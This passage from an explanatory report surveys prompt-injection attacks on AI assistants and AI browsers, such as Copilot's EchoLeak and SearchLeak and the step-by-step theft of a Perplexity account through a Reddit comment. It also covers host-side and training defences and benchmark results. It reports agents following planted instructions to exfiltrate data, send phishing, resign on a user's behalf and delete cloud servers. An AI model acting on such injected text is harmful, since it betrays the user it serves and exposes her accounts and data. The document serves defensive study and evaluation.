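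Microsoft assumes these measures may miss some injections, and designs its systems so that a successful injection "will not lead to security impacts for customers". It compares this to the protections in operating systems that keep a memory error from becoming a break-in. Microsoft lists fine-grained permissions, blocks on known exfiltration methods, and user consent among its safeguards. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft a message but the user must send it. Microsoft also calls an injection a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, which is close to Thacker's position.

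Microsoft's stated position therefore favors securing the host. But the "guarantee" of a deterministic rule covers only what its developers thought to include, and EchoLeak got past two host controls that covered too little. Microsoft says that when someone reports a flaw, it also looks for variants and tries to protect against the whole class. Its earlier work on images and links evidently had not covered the second Markdown notation or the Teams service.

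Microsoft has since added another filter in front of the assistant. In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced that Defender for Office 365, its mail security product, would detect prompt injections in email and quarantine those it identified with high confidence. According to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Defender for Office 365 Blocks Prompt Injections* (2026), Defender treats such messages as phishing and stops them before they reach a mailbox. This may catch many crude attacks. But Defender still has to distinguish injections from ordinary text, which Microsoft's classifier failed to do in 2025, and it checks only mail.

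### A second Microsoft service fetches the attacker's address

In June 2026 the security company Varonis disclosed a leak in Copilot's enterprise search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a link to a genuine Microsoft address with the attacker's instructions in its search field, so the attack did not rely on instructions planted in a retrieved email. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot carried out the instructions as if she had typed them. In the demonstration, Copilot searched her mailbox and put the title of a message into an image address; such titles often contain security codes.

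Microsoft also tried to block images in answers. The host wrapped the answer in a block that made the browser show it as plain text, but only after the model had finished writing. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, so it had already requested the image. The Content Security Policy would still have blocked a direct request to the attacker's server, but it permitted requests to Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from any address it receives, so Bing contacted the attacker's server instead.

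The Teams service had the same weakness a year earlier. Bing's domain was already on the list of permitted image sources that Ravia published in 2025. Taler advises security teams to check such lists for any domain whose servers fetch addresses supplied by users. Only Microsoft can act on this advice for Copilot's page, because Microsoft writes the list.

Microsoft's advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), rates the flaw critical. Its numerical score is only 6.5, however, partly because the attack requires a click. Microsoft had again fixed the flaw on the server and knew of no exploitation.

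SearchLeak also exposes a problem for defences that depend on where text came from. Labelling mail from strangers as untrusted would not stop this attack, because the attacker's words arrived in the place reserved for the user's request. The host would have to treat text from a link as untrusted until the user had read it and chosen to submit it.

Varonis found two more leaks of this type in the consumer version of Copilot, called Reprompt and CoSnitch. Varonis writes on the Cloud Security Alliance's site that in Reprompt, one click on a link started a session in which further commands came from the attacker's server, even after the user had closed the chat. Inspecting the link did not reveal what the attacker would take. United Nations University reports that CoSnitch also began with a single link, and that neither Microsoft nor Varonis knew of any attackers using it.

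Companies have used instructions in links on real users, though to promote themselves rather than to steal data. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The prompts told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. No private data leaves, so egress control would not stop these prompts. The host could ask the user before it stores such a memory, but the user would have to recognise the purpose of the instruction.

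### Would least privilege have helped?

An assistant that summarises mail must be able to read mail, but the host can still apply least privilege by limiting access to what each request needs. In the 2024 leak, the user asked about one document, and Copilot then searched her mailbox. A host that limited the model to that document until she asked for more would have stopped the theft at that step, even if the model was completely misled.

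The same limit would not have stopped EchoLeak, because the host retrieved the private material to answer the employee's own question. The unnecessary step was combining that material with a stranger's email, which a question about company policy rarely requires. Reddy and Gujral propose sorting sources into tiers by trust and drawing each answer from a single tier. Copilot would use internal sources by default and include outside mail only when the user asked. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if mail from unknown outside senders never helps answer questions about internal projects.

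The authors are less confident in their table of defences, where they mark the internal-only default as failing against exfiltration that needs no click. They pass strict limits on image sources and human approval. They ran no experiments, so these marks are judgements. Both claims could hold if the default keeps the email out of most answers but does nothing once the user asks for outside mail.

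A request to summarise today's mail is such a case. It brings the stranger's paragraph into the prompt by design, and the tiers do not separate it from the bank's message, because the bank is an outside sender too. The host could summarise each message in a separate run of the model, with no other mail in the prompt, and join the summaries itself. The stranger could then distort only the summary of his own message. But the assistant would no longer detect that two messages concern the same meeting, and a follow-up question about the whole list would put the texts in one prompt again unless the host kept them apart. Systems that attach labels to data are meant to avoid this choice by allowing the texts in the same prompt and restricting where the result may go.

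Administrators can also limit what an attacker can steal. Microsoft describes sensitivity labels that keep chosen files out of Copilot's summaries. Ravia says that, as far as his team knows, no setting could have prevented EchoLeak. These claims can both be true, because a label on a salary file does not protect an ordinary email. Customers who use labels also have to decide in advance which of thousands of documents matter.

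Least privilege would have helped most if applied to the page that displayed Copilot's answer. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send mail on its own, so Microsoft had already withheld the most obvious dangerous permission. But the page could load images through services that could contact any server, which a summary of mail does not require. Blocking every image whose address the model wrote would have prevented the automatic leak in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, without anyone having to recognise the attack or check each Microsoft service.

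Links are harder to give up, because a user may need one to join tomorrow's meeting. The host could show only links that appear exactly in a message it retrieved, so that the model could not add private data to them. An attacker could still leak a small amount of data by supplying several links and having the model choose among them according to what it had read. When the user clicked a link, the attacker would learn which one the model had chosen.

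## AI browsers and the rule that keeps websites apart

Copilot works with one company's mail and files. The agent in an AI browser can read any website its user can, including those the user is signed in to, and many of these agents can also click and type. Browsers have long had a rule that stops websites from accessing each other's data, but it does not restrict the agent.

### The same-origin policy

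An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address, so a page from bank.com and a page from attacker.com have different origins. Under the same-origin policy, code in a page from one origin cannot read the pages or stored data of another. Stored data includes cookies, which are small records that a site uses to recognise a signed-in user.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user who has her bank's site and an attacker's site both open. The attacker's code cannot read or change the bank's page, even if the attacker's page embeds the bank's page in a frame. The browser's own code enforces this at many points.

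The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages but not the user, who can read her balance in one tab and type it into a form in another. An agent acting for her can do the same. If text on an attacker's page gets the agent to copy the balance into a form there, the policy doesn't stop it, because no script crosses from one origin to the other. The bank's server receives a valid cookie, and the browser carries out ordinary clicks and keystrokes. The agent is a confused deputy whose ambient authority covers every account the browser is signed in to.

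AI browsers also have ordinary bugs. The Hacker News' *New Chrome Vulnerability Let Malicious Extensions Escalate Privileges via Gemini Panel* (2026) describes a flaw that let a malicious browser extension run code inside Chrome's Gemini panel. The panel has more rights than a web page, so the attacker could have reached the user's camera, microphone and local files. The flaw was a faulty check, which Google fixed in January 2026. By contrast, when planted text misleads an agent, there may be no error in the browser's code to fix.

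### A Reddit comment that reached a Gmail inbox

The best-known early case is an attack on Comet, the AI browser of the search company Perplexity. Chaikin and Kaul Sahib of Brave, which makes a competing browser, demonstrated it in August 2025 in *Agentic Browser Security*.

1. The attacker posted a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
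2. The user opened the page and clicked Comet's button for a summary.
3. The agent followed the instructions, opened her Perplexity account page and read her email address.
4. It then opened Perplexity's login page with an extra dot at the end of the domain name. This counts as a different domain, so her existing login did not apply, and the agent could ask Perplexity to email her a one-time password.
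5. It opened Gmail, where she was signed in, and read the password.
6. It replied to the Reddit comment with the address and the password, which let the attacker take over her Perplexity account.

A list of malicious servers would not have helped, because the attacker didn't need his own website and the agent sent the data out in an ordinary Reddit reply. The model failed by obeying the comment. The host also failed, because a button for summarising one page gave the agent access to every account in the browser. Either layer could have stopped the theft, but the host needed only to block access to Gmail, which the agent didn't need for summarising a Reddit page.

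Chaikin and Kaul Sahib call the same-origin policy "effectively useless" here. They recommend that browsers mark page content as untrusted, check each action against the user's request, and ask for confirmation before sensitive steps such as sending mail. They also want agentic browsing kept separate from ordinary browsing so that nobody starts it by accident. Three of these four changes would work even if the model still obeyed the comment.

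Perplexity had to fix the flaw, and it took several attempts. Its first fix came two days after Brave's report, and Brave found that fix incomplete the next day. In mid-August the attack seemed to have stopped working, but after publication Brave learned that Perplexity still had not fully fixed the flaw. In October, Brave's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* (2025) described another attack, which reached Comet through text hidden in images of a page.

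### Seven browsers at the University of Washington

Roesner and Kohlbrenner, security researchers at the University of Washington, investigated whether Comet was an exception. They assumed that some prompt injections will succeed and asked what the rest of the browser would then prevent. In January and February 2026 they built test pages on two domains, opened them in seven AI browsers and asked each browser's agent what it could see and do.

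| Browser | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Only after a switch to Agent Mode |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes, in its "auto browse" mode |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
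| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

To steal data across sites, an attacker needs an agent that can read from one site and write to another. In the researchers' first example, the user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a page from a site where she has private data. She asks the agent for a summary. The attacker's page contains instructions to include the embedded page in the summary and enter the summary into a form, which then automatically sends it to the attacker.

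The researchers carried out this attack against OpenAI's Atlas browser in Agent Mode. This version is limited because many sensitive sites block other sites from embedding them, or don't keep the user logged in when embedded. The researchers therefore also ran the attack in reverse, with a malicious embedded frame taking data from the page around it. The reverse version is more worrying because advertisements commonly load in such frames.

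Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet combined reading and typing in the same way, but the researchers found no injection that worked on them. In their basic test, a mild one, the user herself told the agent to follow the page's instructions. Atlas complied, but the other three refused because of their models' guardrails. Roesner and Kohlbrenner argue that in these browsers the same-origin policy protects the user only as well as the agent resists prompt injection.

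Some agents had extra permissions that made a successful injection more dangerous. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read passwords that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome, which is an extension rather than part of the browser, could also run its own JavaScript inside pages and frames, so it could do anything there that the site's own code could do.

The tests recorded what each agent did, but could not always distinguish what the host prevented from what the model declined to do. In Firefox, the limit is clearly in the host. Its button sends the model a fixed request with the text of the main page and nothing from embedded frames, and the user can read the whole request. The source of the limit is less clear for Atlas in ordinary mode. It sometimes included embedded frames in its summaries in early trials but later stopped, which suggests that a model's behavior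 had changed.

One of the problems, false information entering the agent's memory, requires no injection. The test pages stated which animals a fictional Alice liked, and near the end of the experiments Comet listed seven of them, drawn from past conversations and pages the researchers had visited. A false page could have added another animal to the list. The researchers point out that a fake bank site could similarly leave a false telephone number in the agent's memory, which the agent might repeat weeks later.

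Roesner and Kohlbrenner notified all the makers more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that Roesner and Kohlbrenner call thoughtful. OpenAI declined the report because it did not contain a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Perplexity and Firefox's makers had not replied when the paper appeared. The security company Trail of Bits similarly reports in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that the makers of the browsers it had attacked declined coordinated disclosure. It recommends extending the same-origin policy to agents.

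OpenAI's reply makes sense if the model is responsible for security, since nothing has failed until an injection works. But if the host system is responsible, the missing boundary is already a flaw, even before an injection exploits it. Older browser security practice supports the second view. Engineers didn't wait for a particular break-in before putting each site in its own process, so that a break-in at one site would not expose the others.

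The paper advises users to avoid AI browsers for now. On the study's website, Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend only caution, especially with Claude for Chrome.

Atlas no longer exists. BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2026) reports OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that it would retire the browser on 9 August. OpenAI's stated reason was that people are reluctant to change browsers. Many of Atlas's features moved to the ChatGPT app, an extension for other browsers and a browser for agents that runs on OpenAI's servers, so the same questions apply to those products.

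### Chrome's limits on its agent

Google published its own design a few weeks before the Washington tests. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to all AI browsers. He describes several layers of defence around a planning model, a version of Gemini that reads pages and proposes the next action.

**Agent Origin Sets** are the layer closest to the same-origin policy. For each task, Chrome is meant to keep two lists of origins. The agent may read pages from origins on the read-only list, and may also click and type on pages from origins on the read-writable list. Suppose the user asks it to collect the ingredients of a recipe and put them in her basket at an online grocer. The recipe site goes on the first list and the grocer on the second, and the agent can send what it reads only to the grocer. An advertisement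 embedded in the recipe page comes from another origin, so Chrome does not show it to the model. Her bank is on neither list, so the agent cannot use it even though she is signed in there.

The planning model proposes any new site it needs, and a separate gating function decides whether that site is relevant to the task. The user can also share open pages with the agent, but the planning model still needs the gating function's approval to add other sites. Browser code then enforces the lists of allowed sites, for example by withholding data from unlisted sites from the agent.

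The enforcement is therefore deterministic, but the contents of the lists depend on a model's judgement. The gating function does not read web pages, so a page cannot give it instructions. The planning model, which proposes the sites, does read them. An attacker could try to steer the planning model towards a domain that the gating function might accept as relevant because of its name, such as a supposed coupon site for the grocer.

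**The User Alignment Critic** is a second model that checks each action the planning model proposes and vetoes any that do not serve the user's goal. It receives only metadata about the action, not the content of the page. After a veto, the planning model tries another action, and after repeated failures it can return control to the user. Parker says CaMeL, a research system from Google DeepMind, partly inspired this design.

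The critic avoids the main weakness of filters that read the suspect text, which is that the text can mislead them too, but it also has less information. It can probably detect that opening Gmail is unrelated to summarising a Reddit page. It would have more trouble detecting wrong information in a reply to the right colleague, because the user requested that action.

Chrome asks the user to confirm before the agent visits a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical portals. It also asks before signing in with a stored password, which the model never sees. The agent "will try to pause" for confirmation before a purchase, a message or another consequential step, but unlike the check based on a list, this depends on a model recognising that the step is consequential.

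**Injection detection** adds a classifier that checks every page the agent sees and blocks actions based on content it classifies as a deliberate attack. Parker concedes that the classifier cannot catch every attack.

| Part of Chrome's design | Who or what decides | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training and marking that favour the user's instructions | Planning model | Probabilistic |
| Adding a site to an origin set | Gating function, which reads no web content | Probabilistic |
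| Keeping the agent within the sets | Browser code | Deterministic |
| Restricting web addresses that the model writes to known, public ones | Browser code | Deterministic |
| Vetoing actions that do not fit the task | User Alignment Critic | Probabilistic |
| Asking before sensitive sites | A fixed list, then the user | Deterministic |
| Asking before a sign-in with a stored password | Chrome, then the user | Apparently deterministic |
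| Asking before purchases and messages | Largely models, then the user | Probabilistic |
| Detecting injections in pages | Classifier | Probabilistic |

Chrome uses a "deterministic" check to decide when to ask the user, but the outcome still depends on the user's answer. Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite earlier studies in which people overlooked warnings or grew so used to them that they approved everything.

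### What has changed in Chrome since December 2025

Parker said that the product's first version tracked the read-writable set but not the read-only set, so that the team could see how the limits affected real tasks. This fits the Washington tests, in which Chrome with Gemini still read embedded frames from other origins in early 2026. Without the read-only set, Chrome limits where the agent can act but does not limit everything it reads, so an injection in an unrelated advertisement can still reach the model.

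Google released the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026). At first, only paying subscribers in the United States could use it.

In *Future Mode Part 2*, published in August, Berschadski (2026) describes the security design again, this time for business customers. He repeats the limit on origins, the critic and the human approvals, but does not say whether Chrome now enforces the read-only set. He adds that a company's rules against moving sensitive data now apply to the agent as well as the employee, so the agent cannot export data that its user may not, and that Chrome's history marks the background pages the agent opened. The data rules are a form of egress control, and they work only for data that the company's policies can identify.

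An independent test came the next day, at the Black Hat security conference. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026) reports on attacks by the security company Zenity against Comet, Atlas, Edge, Chrome and the Claude extension. Zenity's researchers planted text in calendar invitations, emails and social media posts. A calendar invitation made Comet take over a PC, because Comet could write to local files. Perplexity has since fixed that flaw. The Claude extension sent phishing emails and read one-time passcodes from the user's mail.

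Chrome did best. The researchers could not reach local files through it, and they struggled to make it contact a malicious address, succeeding only when they gave Gemini the address in pieces to assemble. A rule that admits only known, public addresses should block a new malicious one however it was assembled, so the rule either had a gap or did not cover that route. The researchers also made Gemini delete servers in an Amazon cloud account. That is surely a consequential step, so either the checks failed to catch it or the user approved it. Google was the only one of the five companies to patch every flaw Zenity reported.

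Google has also expanded its testing. Its *Mirror Dimension for Agents* describes an imitation web of simulated sites where engineers can plant an injection in any image, text or label, at any stage of a task. The agent sees ordinary addresses such as YouTube's, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently. These tests help Google find weaknesses, but passing them does not guarantee safety. In its guidance for developers, Chrome says the nature of language models makes it "impossible to guarantee safety inside the model itself", as quoted in Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*.

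### ceLLMate: rules for web requests

Chrome's two lists separate one site from another and reading from writing. They do not separate commenting on a GitLab issue from deleting the whole project, because both are writing on the same site. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) built a system that makes finer distinctions. One of them, Earlence Fernandes, also co-wrote the papers that earlier presented this approach as a promising direction.

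The researchers first tried rules on the agent's actions. In the attack on OpenAI's Operator, planted text sent the agent to Hacker News, where the user was signed in. When the researchers forbade an agent to go directly to that site, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked on the result. An agent can reach the same page by too many routes to list. Rules about single clicks fail too, since the same click may open an email on one page and delete it on another.

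ceLLMate therefore applies its rules to the requests that the browser sends to the website, which have stable meanings. On GitLab, for instance, one particular address receives every request to add a login key to the user's account. The system works in four steps.

1. The website's developers publish an "agent sitemap", a list that gives each type of request a plain name, such as "view cart" or "place order".
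2. They or another trusted party write policies that allow or forbid these actions, or allow them on a condition, such as an order total of at most 50 dollars.
3. When the user states a task, a language model picks the sites and the smallest set of policies that the task needs. It sees only her request and the policies, never a web page. She then confirms the choice.
4. A browser extension checks every request and blocks whatever the chosen policies do not allow, including requests to unrelated sites. The permissions stay fixed until she changes them.

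A limit of 50 dollars per order would let a misled agent place two orders of 49 dollars, so ceLLMate can also count requests. Amazon's order request does not contain the total, so the extension reads it from the checkout page and stores it until the order goes out.

Like Chrome's gating function, ceLLMate uses a model, but its model chooses the policies before the agent has read anything. The model can still choose wrongly by accident, but an attacker has no opportunity to influence the choice, however often he tries. ceLLMate is less flexible than Chrome. If the agent discovers halfway through that it needs another site, Chrome can add one, while ceLLMate blocks the request. ceLLMate also requires the user to name the site, so it would grant no access for "purchase a coffee maker". As designed, it would grant none for "summarise this page" either, unless the browser supplied the address.

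Meng and colleagues tested how well models choose policies on 209 tasks in shopping, travel and version control. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each chose exactly the right set in at least 94 per cent of tasks in every category. They did less well when they also had to fill in conditions such as price limits, with 81 to 97 per cent correct on the 32 shopping tasks that had them. The models sometimes gave the agent too much permission and sometimes too little, as when one allowed it to create a list but not to rename it.

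ceLLMate's enforcement was tested against the worst case, an agent entirely under the attacker's control. Twelve scripts directly attempted attacks on GitLab, such as stealing access tokens, deleting projects and adding the attacker's login key. The user's task was only to comment on an issue or vote for it. ceLLMate blocked all 12.

This result confirms that the extension enforces its rules, but it covers one site and two simple tasks. The benchmark that supplied the goals also has attacks on a Reddit-like site, which the researchers left out because the attacker wants the agent to post phishing or harassment. Those tasks permit posting, and ceLLMate does not check what a post contains or track whether a stranger's text influenced a request.

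The extension adds little overhead. Eleven page visits on GitLab took 13.9 seconds without it and between 14.9 and 16.0 seconds with it, a delay of 7 to 15 per cent that grew with the size of the sitemap. It used about 25 megabytes of memory. The greater burden is on website developers, who must write a sitemap and keep it up to date. The researchers did this by hand for 51 GitLab functions, and they hope that sites will adopt sitemaps as they adopted other security headers and files. If a sitemap leaves out an action, the user is no better protected than without the extension. Google, by contrast, can put its coarser limits into Chrome without any help from websites.

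### Strangers' text on trusted sites

Eric Lawrence, a Microsoft engineer with long experience of browser security, argues in *AI Injection Attacks*, on his blog text/plain, that a browser can't protect its agent just by blocking bad sites or allowing only good ones. He works on SmartScreen, Microsoft's service for blocking dangerous sites. He calls blocking "wildly insufficient" because new bad sites appear every second and nobody is likely to recognise one that attacks agents. Allowing only good sites fails because they also carry comments, advertisements and snippets of text from elsewhere. The Comet attack came from Reddit, which any list of good sites would include.

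The same-origin policy has always had a version of this problem. It treats everything from one origin as belonging to one party, so if a stranger puts a script into a comment on a shop's page, the script runs with the shop's rights. Websites defend against this by removing code from comments before displaying them. They cannot remove instructions to an agent in the same way, because those instructions are ordinary sentences.

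Chrome's design partly answers the objection, because the origin sets do not depend on whether a site is trustworthy. The agent may read a malicious comment on Reddit, but Gmail and Perplexity are irrelevant to summarizing that page. If the gating function correctly excluded those two sites, it would have stopped the attack on Comet before the agent obtained the email address, even if the comment had completely misled the model.

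The sets help much less when everything happens on one site. Gmail contains the user's private messages and strangers' messages, and it can send mail. If she asks the agent to answer a message there, Gmail has to be on the read-writable list, and the agent can read the bank's message and mail it to the attacker without leaving the permitted origin. GitHub has the same combination, with public issues beside private code. Here Chrome must rely on the critic, the classifier and the agent's attempt to pause before it sends something. These are all probabilistic, so the protection again depends on models.

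ceLLMate could do better with some of these tasks, provided that Google wrote a sitemap for Gmail. A request to summarise the mail would come with permission to read and no permission to send. If the user wanted a reply, the host would have to allow sending, and could at best restrict the recipient.

That leaves the user's approval, which works only if the agent cannot give it for her. Many websites ask for consent on an ordinary page, where an agent can click the button. *The Agent Clicks Approve*, a paper of October 2026, reports that text injected into a page makes browser agents authorize access that the task did not include. Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that browsers reserve certain actions for real users, through controls the agent cannot use.

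Lawrence also considers running the agent in an isolated machine without the user's data or logins. A misled agent could do little damage there, but it also couldn't book a restaurant table and email her husband a reminder. Google does part of this. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, the agent in the Gemini app, which is separate from Chrome's auto browse, browses by default in isolated virtual machines in Google's cloud. This protects the files on the user's computer. But when she asks about her electricity bill, the agent still has to read her mail and use the supplier's customer portal, and both may contain text that a stranger wrote.

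## Training models to ignore planted instructions

In the University of Washington's tests, three AI browsers relied only on their models' guardrails to resist the test page's instructions. To build this resistance, developers train a model to rank the sources of its instructions or to expect outside data in a marked field. They also screen its input with classifiers, run automated attacks on it, and retrain it on the attacks that succeed.

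### Ranked sources and marked data

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compare language models to operating systems, which run their own core code in a privileged "kernel mode" and ordinary programs in a restricted one. A language model treats every instruction, even a stranger's, as if it ran in kernel mode. They propose that the model should defer to the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. The developer's instructions outrank the user's, and both outrank text that a tool returns. The OpenAI team trained GPT-3.5 on artificial examples of such conflicts, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). This later paper extends the ranking to five levels and penalises serious violations more heavily.

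Under the ranking, the mail assistant should clearly ignore a stranger's instruction to "forward the bank's message", because the user asked only for a summary. The ranking helps less when the stranger presents the forwarding as a step that the summary requires, because the model must first notice that the instruction conflicts with the user's request.

A language model's ranking of instructions is only a learned tendency, whereas the processor enforces an operating system's privileged mode. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model with the hierarchy. Attacks that already existed scored 0.68 on one benchmark and 0.75 on another, where 1 means complete success.

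*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates prompt and data more explicitly. A front end, which is ordinary host code, sends the developer's prompt and the outside data to the model as two distinct parts of a "structured query". The researchers take a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions and train it to follow only those in the prompt part. This resembles the parameterised queries that prevent SQL injection, except that the model has only learned to respect the separation. The researchers reported that the models resisted a wide class of hand-written injections, including some adapted to the defence, and lost little usefulness. SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are later defences in the same family.

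Classifiers leave the main model unchanged. A typical one is a small language model trained on harmless prompts and known injections, and the host runs it on incoming text. Anthropic's classifiers, which it calls probes, inspect tool output before the main model acts on it.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

All of these methods depend on the examples that the developers collected. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a way to keep producing new ones. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on that text and returns the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises and resubmits the injection several times before settling on a final version. Its training rewards successful attacks, so it also improves over time.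 It has an advantage over outsiders because it sees the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show users.

In OpenAI's demonstration, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to her chief executive. When she later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email, followed the instructions and resigned on her behalf instead of writing the reply.

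OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacks that currently succeed. By December 2025, when OpenAI published its account, it had already released one such version to all Atlas users. OpenAI also uses records of successful attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards around the model. Only the developer can do this training, and users have nothing to install. The training covers the attacks that OpenAI's attacker discovers and others similar enough for it to carry over.

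### How AgentDojo measures an attack

Researchers on both sides of the debate report results on AgentDojo, a simulated office in which an agent works for a user while an attacker plants text. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four environments, each with its own tools, user tasks and attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases.

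| Environment | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Test cases | Example of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 | Send a security code to the attacker |
| Slack (team chat, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 | Send a colleague a phishing link |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | Book the most expensive hotel in Paris |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | Send the attacker as much money as possible |

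The planted text sits where a stranger could put it, such as in the body of an email. After each run, ordinary code checks whether the agent sent the email or transferred the money. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that misled the agent might also mislead the judge.

They report three figures: the share of user tasks the agent completes without an attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task under attack without harmful side effects, and the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the attacker reaches their goal. The first two matter because an agent could be perfectly secure by refusing every task.

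The standard attack is a message telling the agent to do something important before the user's task. In 2024 it worked against the best agents less than a quarter of the time, although those agents also failed more than a third of their tasks when nobody attacked them. More capable models were often easier to attack, partly because weaker ones could not carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

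In one of the most effective defences in these early tests, the model chose the tools that the user's task needed before the agent read any outside text, and the host withheld the rest. This cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o to 7.5 per cent. It could not help in the 17 per cent of cases where the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attacker's.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a version with more than 900 task combinations. But many developers tested their defences only against the attacks that came with the benchmark.

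### Twelve defences against attackers who could adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) showed how misleading such tests can be. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, knowing how each worked and using plenty of computing power. The original papers had reported attack success near zero for most of these defences.

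Each of their attacks repeatedly proposes texts, scores how close each one came to working, and revises the best candidates. Gradient-based attacks use the model's internal values to decide which words to replace. In the reinforcement learning attacks, a language model proposes texts and training rewards it for better scores. The search attacks keep a pool of candidates and ask a language model to vary the most promising ones. People can also follow the same steps by hand.

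Ten of the twelve defences address prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly address jailbreaks, in which the user herself tries to get forbidden content. RPO failed in 98 per cent of cases and Circuit Breakers in 100 per cent.

| Defence | Method | Success of the automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks parts of the prompt by source | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
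| StruQ | Training with separate prompt and data | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on examples of injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifiers | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Checks whether a model still repeats a secret key | Above 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Compares the agent's actions with a second run on a different request | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

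The same Spotlighting and Sandwiching defences had let through as little as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks, and Meta SecAlign had reported 2 per cent. Many of the successful texts did not look like attacks. In one, the attacker wrote that company policy required the agent to log every calendar change by deleting a certain file. In another, the attacker presented the steps as a credential check that the agent had to complete before it could serve the user, a case where a ranking of sources gives little guidance. Against StruQ, the attacker often imitated the developer's instructions inside the data.

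More than 500 people also competed for 20,000 dollars in prizes. They faced 40 challenges built from AgentDojo tasks, with various models and defences, and collectively beat every one. The researchers compared the people directly with the automated search on a selection of cases. The people succeeded in all of them and the search in 69 per cent.

A success rate of 96 per cent here means that the attacker eventually found a working text in 96 per cent of the test cases, after many revisions and with detailed feedback. It does not mean that 96 of 100 planted emails would work. The contestants could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and the search attack received each classifier's confidence score. A stranger who emails an office worker gets none of this feedback, but he may be able to subscribe to the same assistant and practise on his own account until he has a text that works.

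Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. In StruQ's test, for instance, the attacker only tried to make the model output a fixed phrase. The results undermine the original claims of near-perfect protection. They are weaker evidence about how well a restriction in the host system would withstand attack, since all twelve defences rely on a model to resist or detect the attack. Narisetty and colleagues add that researchers have also tested most systems that enforce rules outside the model only on fixed sets of attacks.

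The most useful finding for defenders comes from older work on image classifiers. Training on a fixed collection of attacks failed there too, but searching for new attacks at every training step made the classifiers robust, at least against the kinds of attack included in the search. OpenAI's loop for Atlas is closer to this second method than StruQ was.

### Success rates in 2026

Developers' published figures have improved quickly since then. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, in which strong attacks got through Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 per cent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with 100. Rates for some rivals reached 92 per cent. By May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly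 0.1 per cent for single attempts and around 5 to 6 per cent after 100 adaptive attempts, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark.

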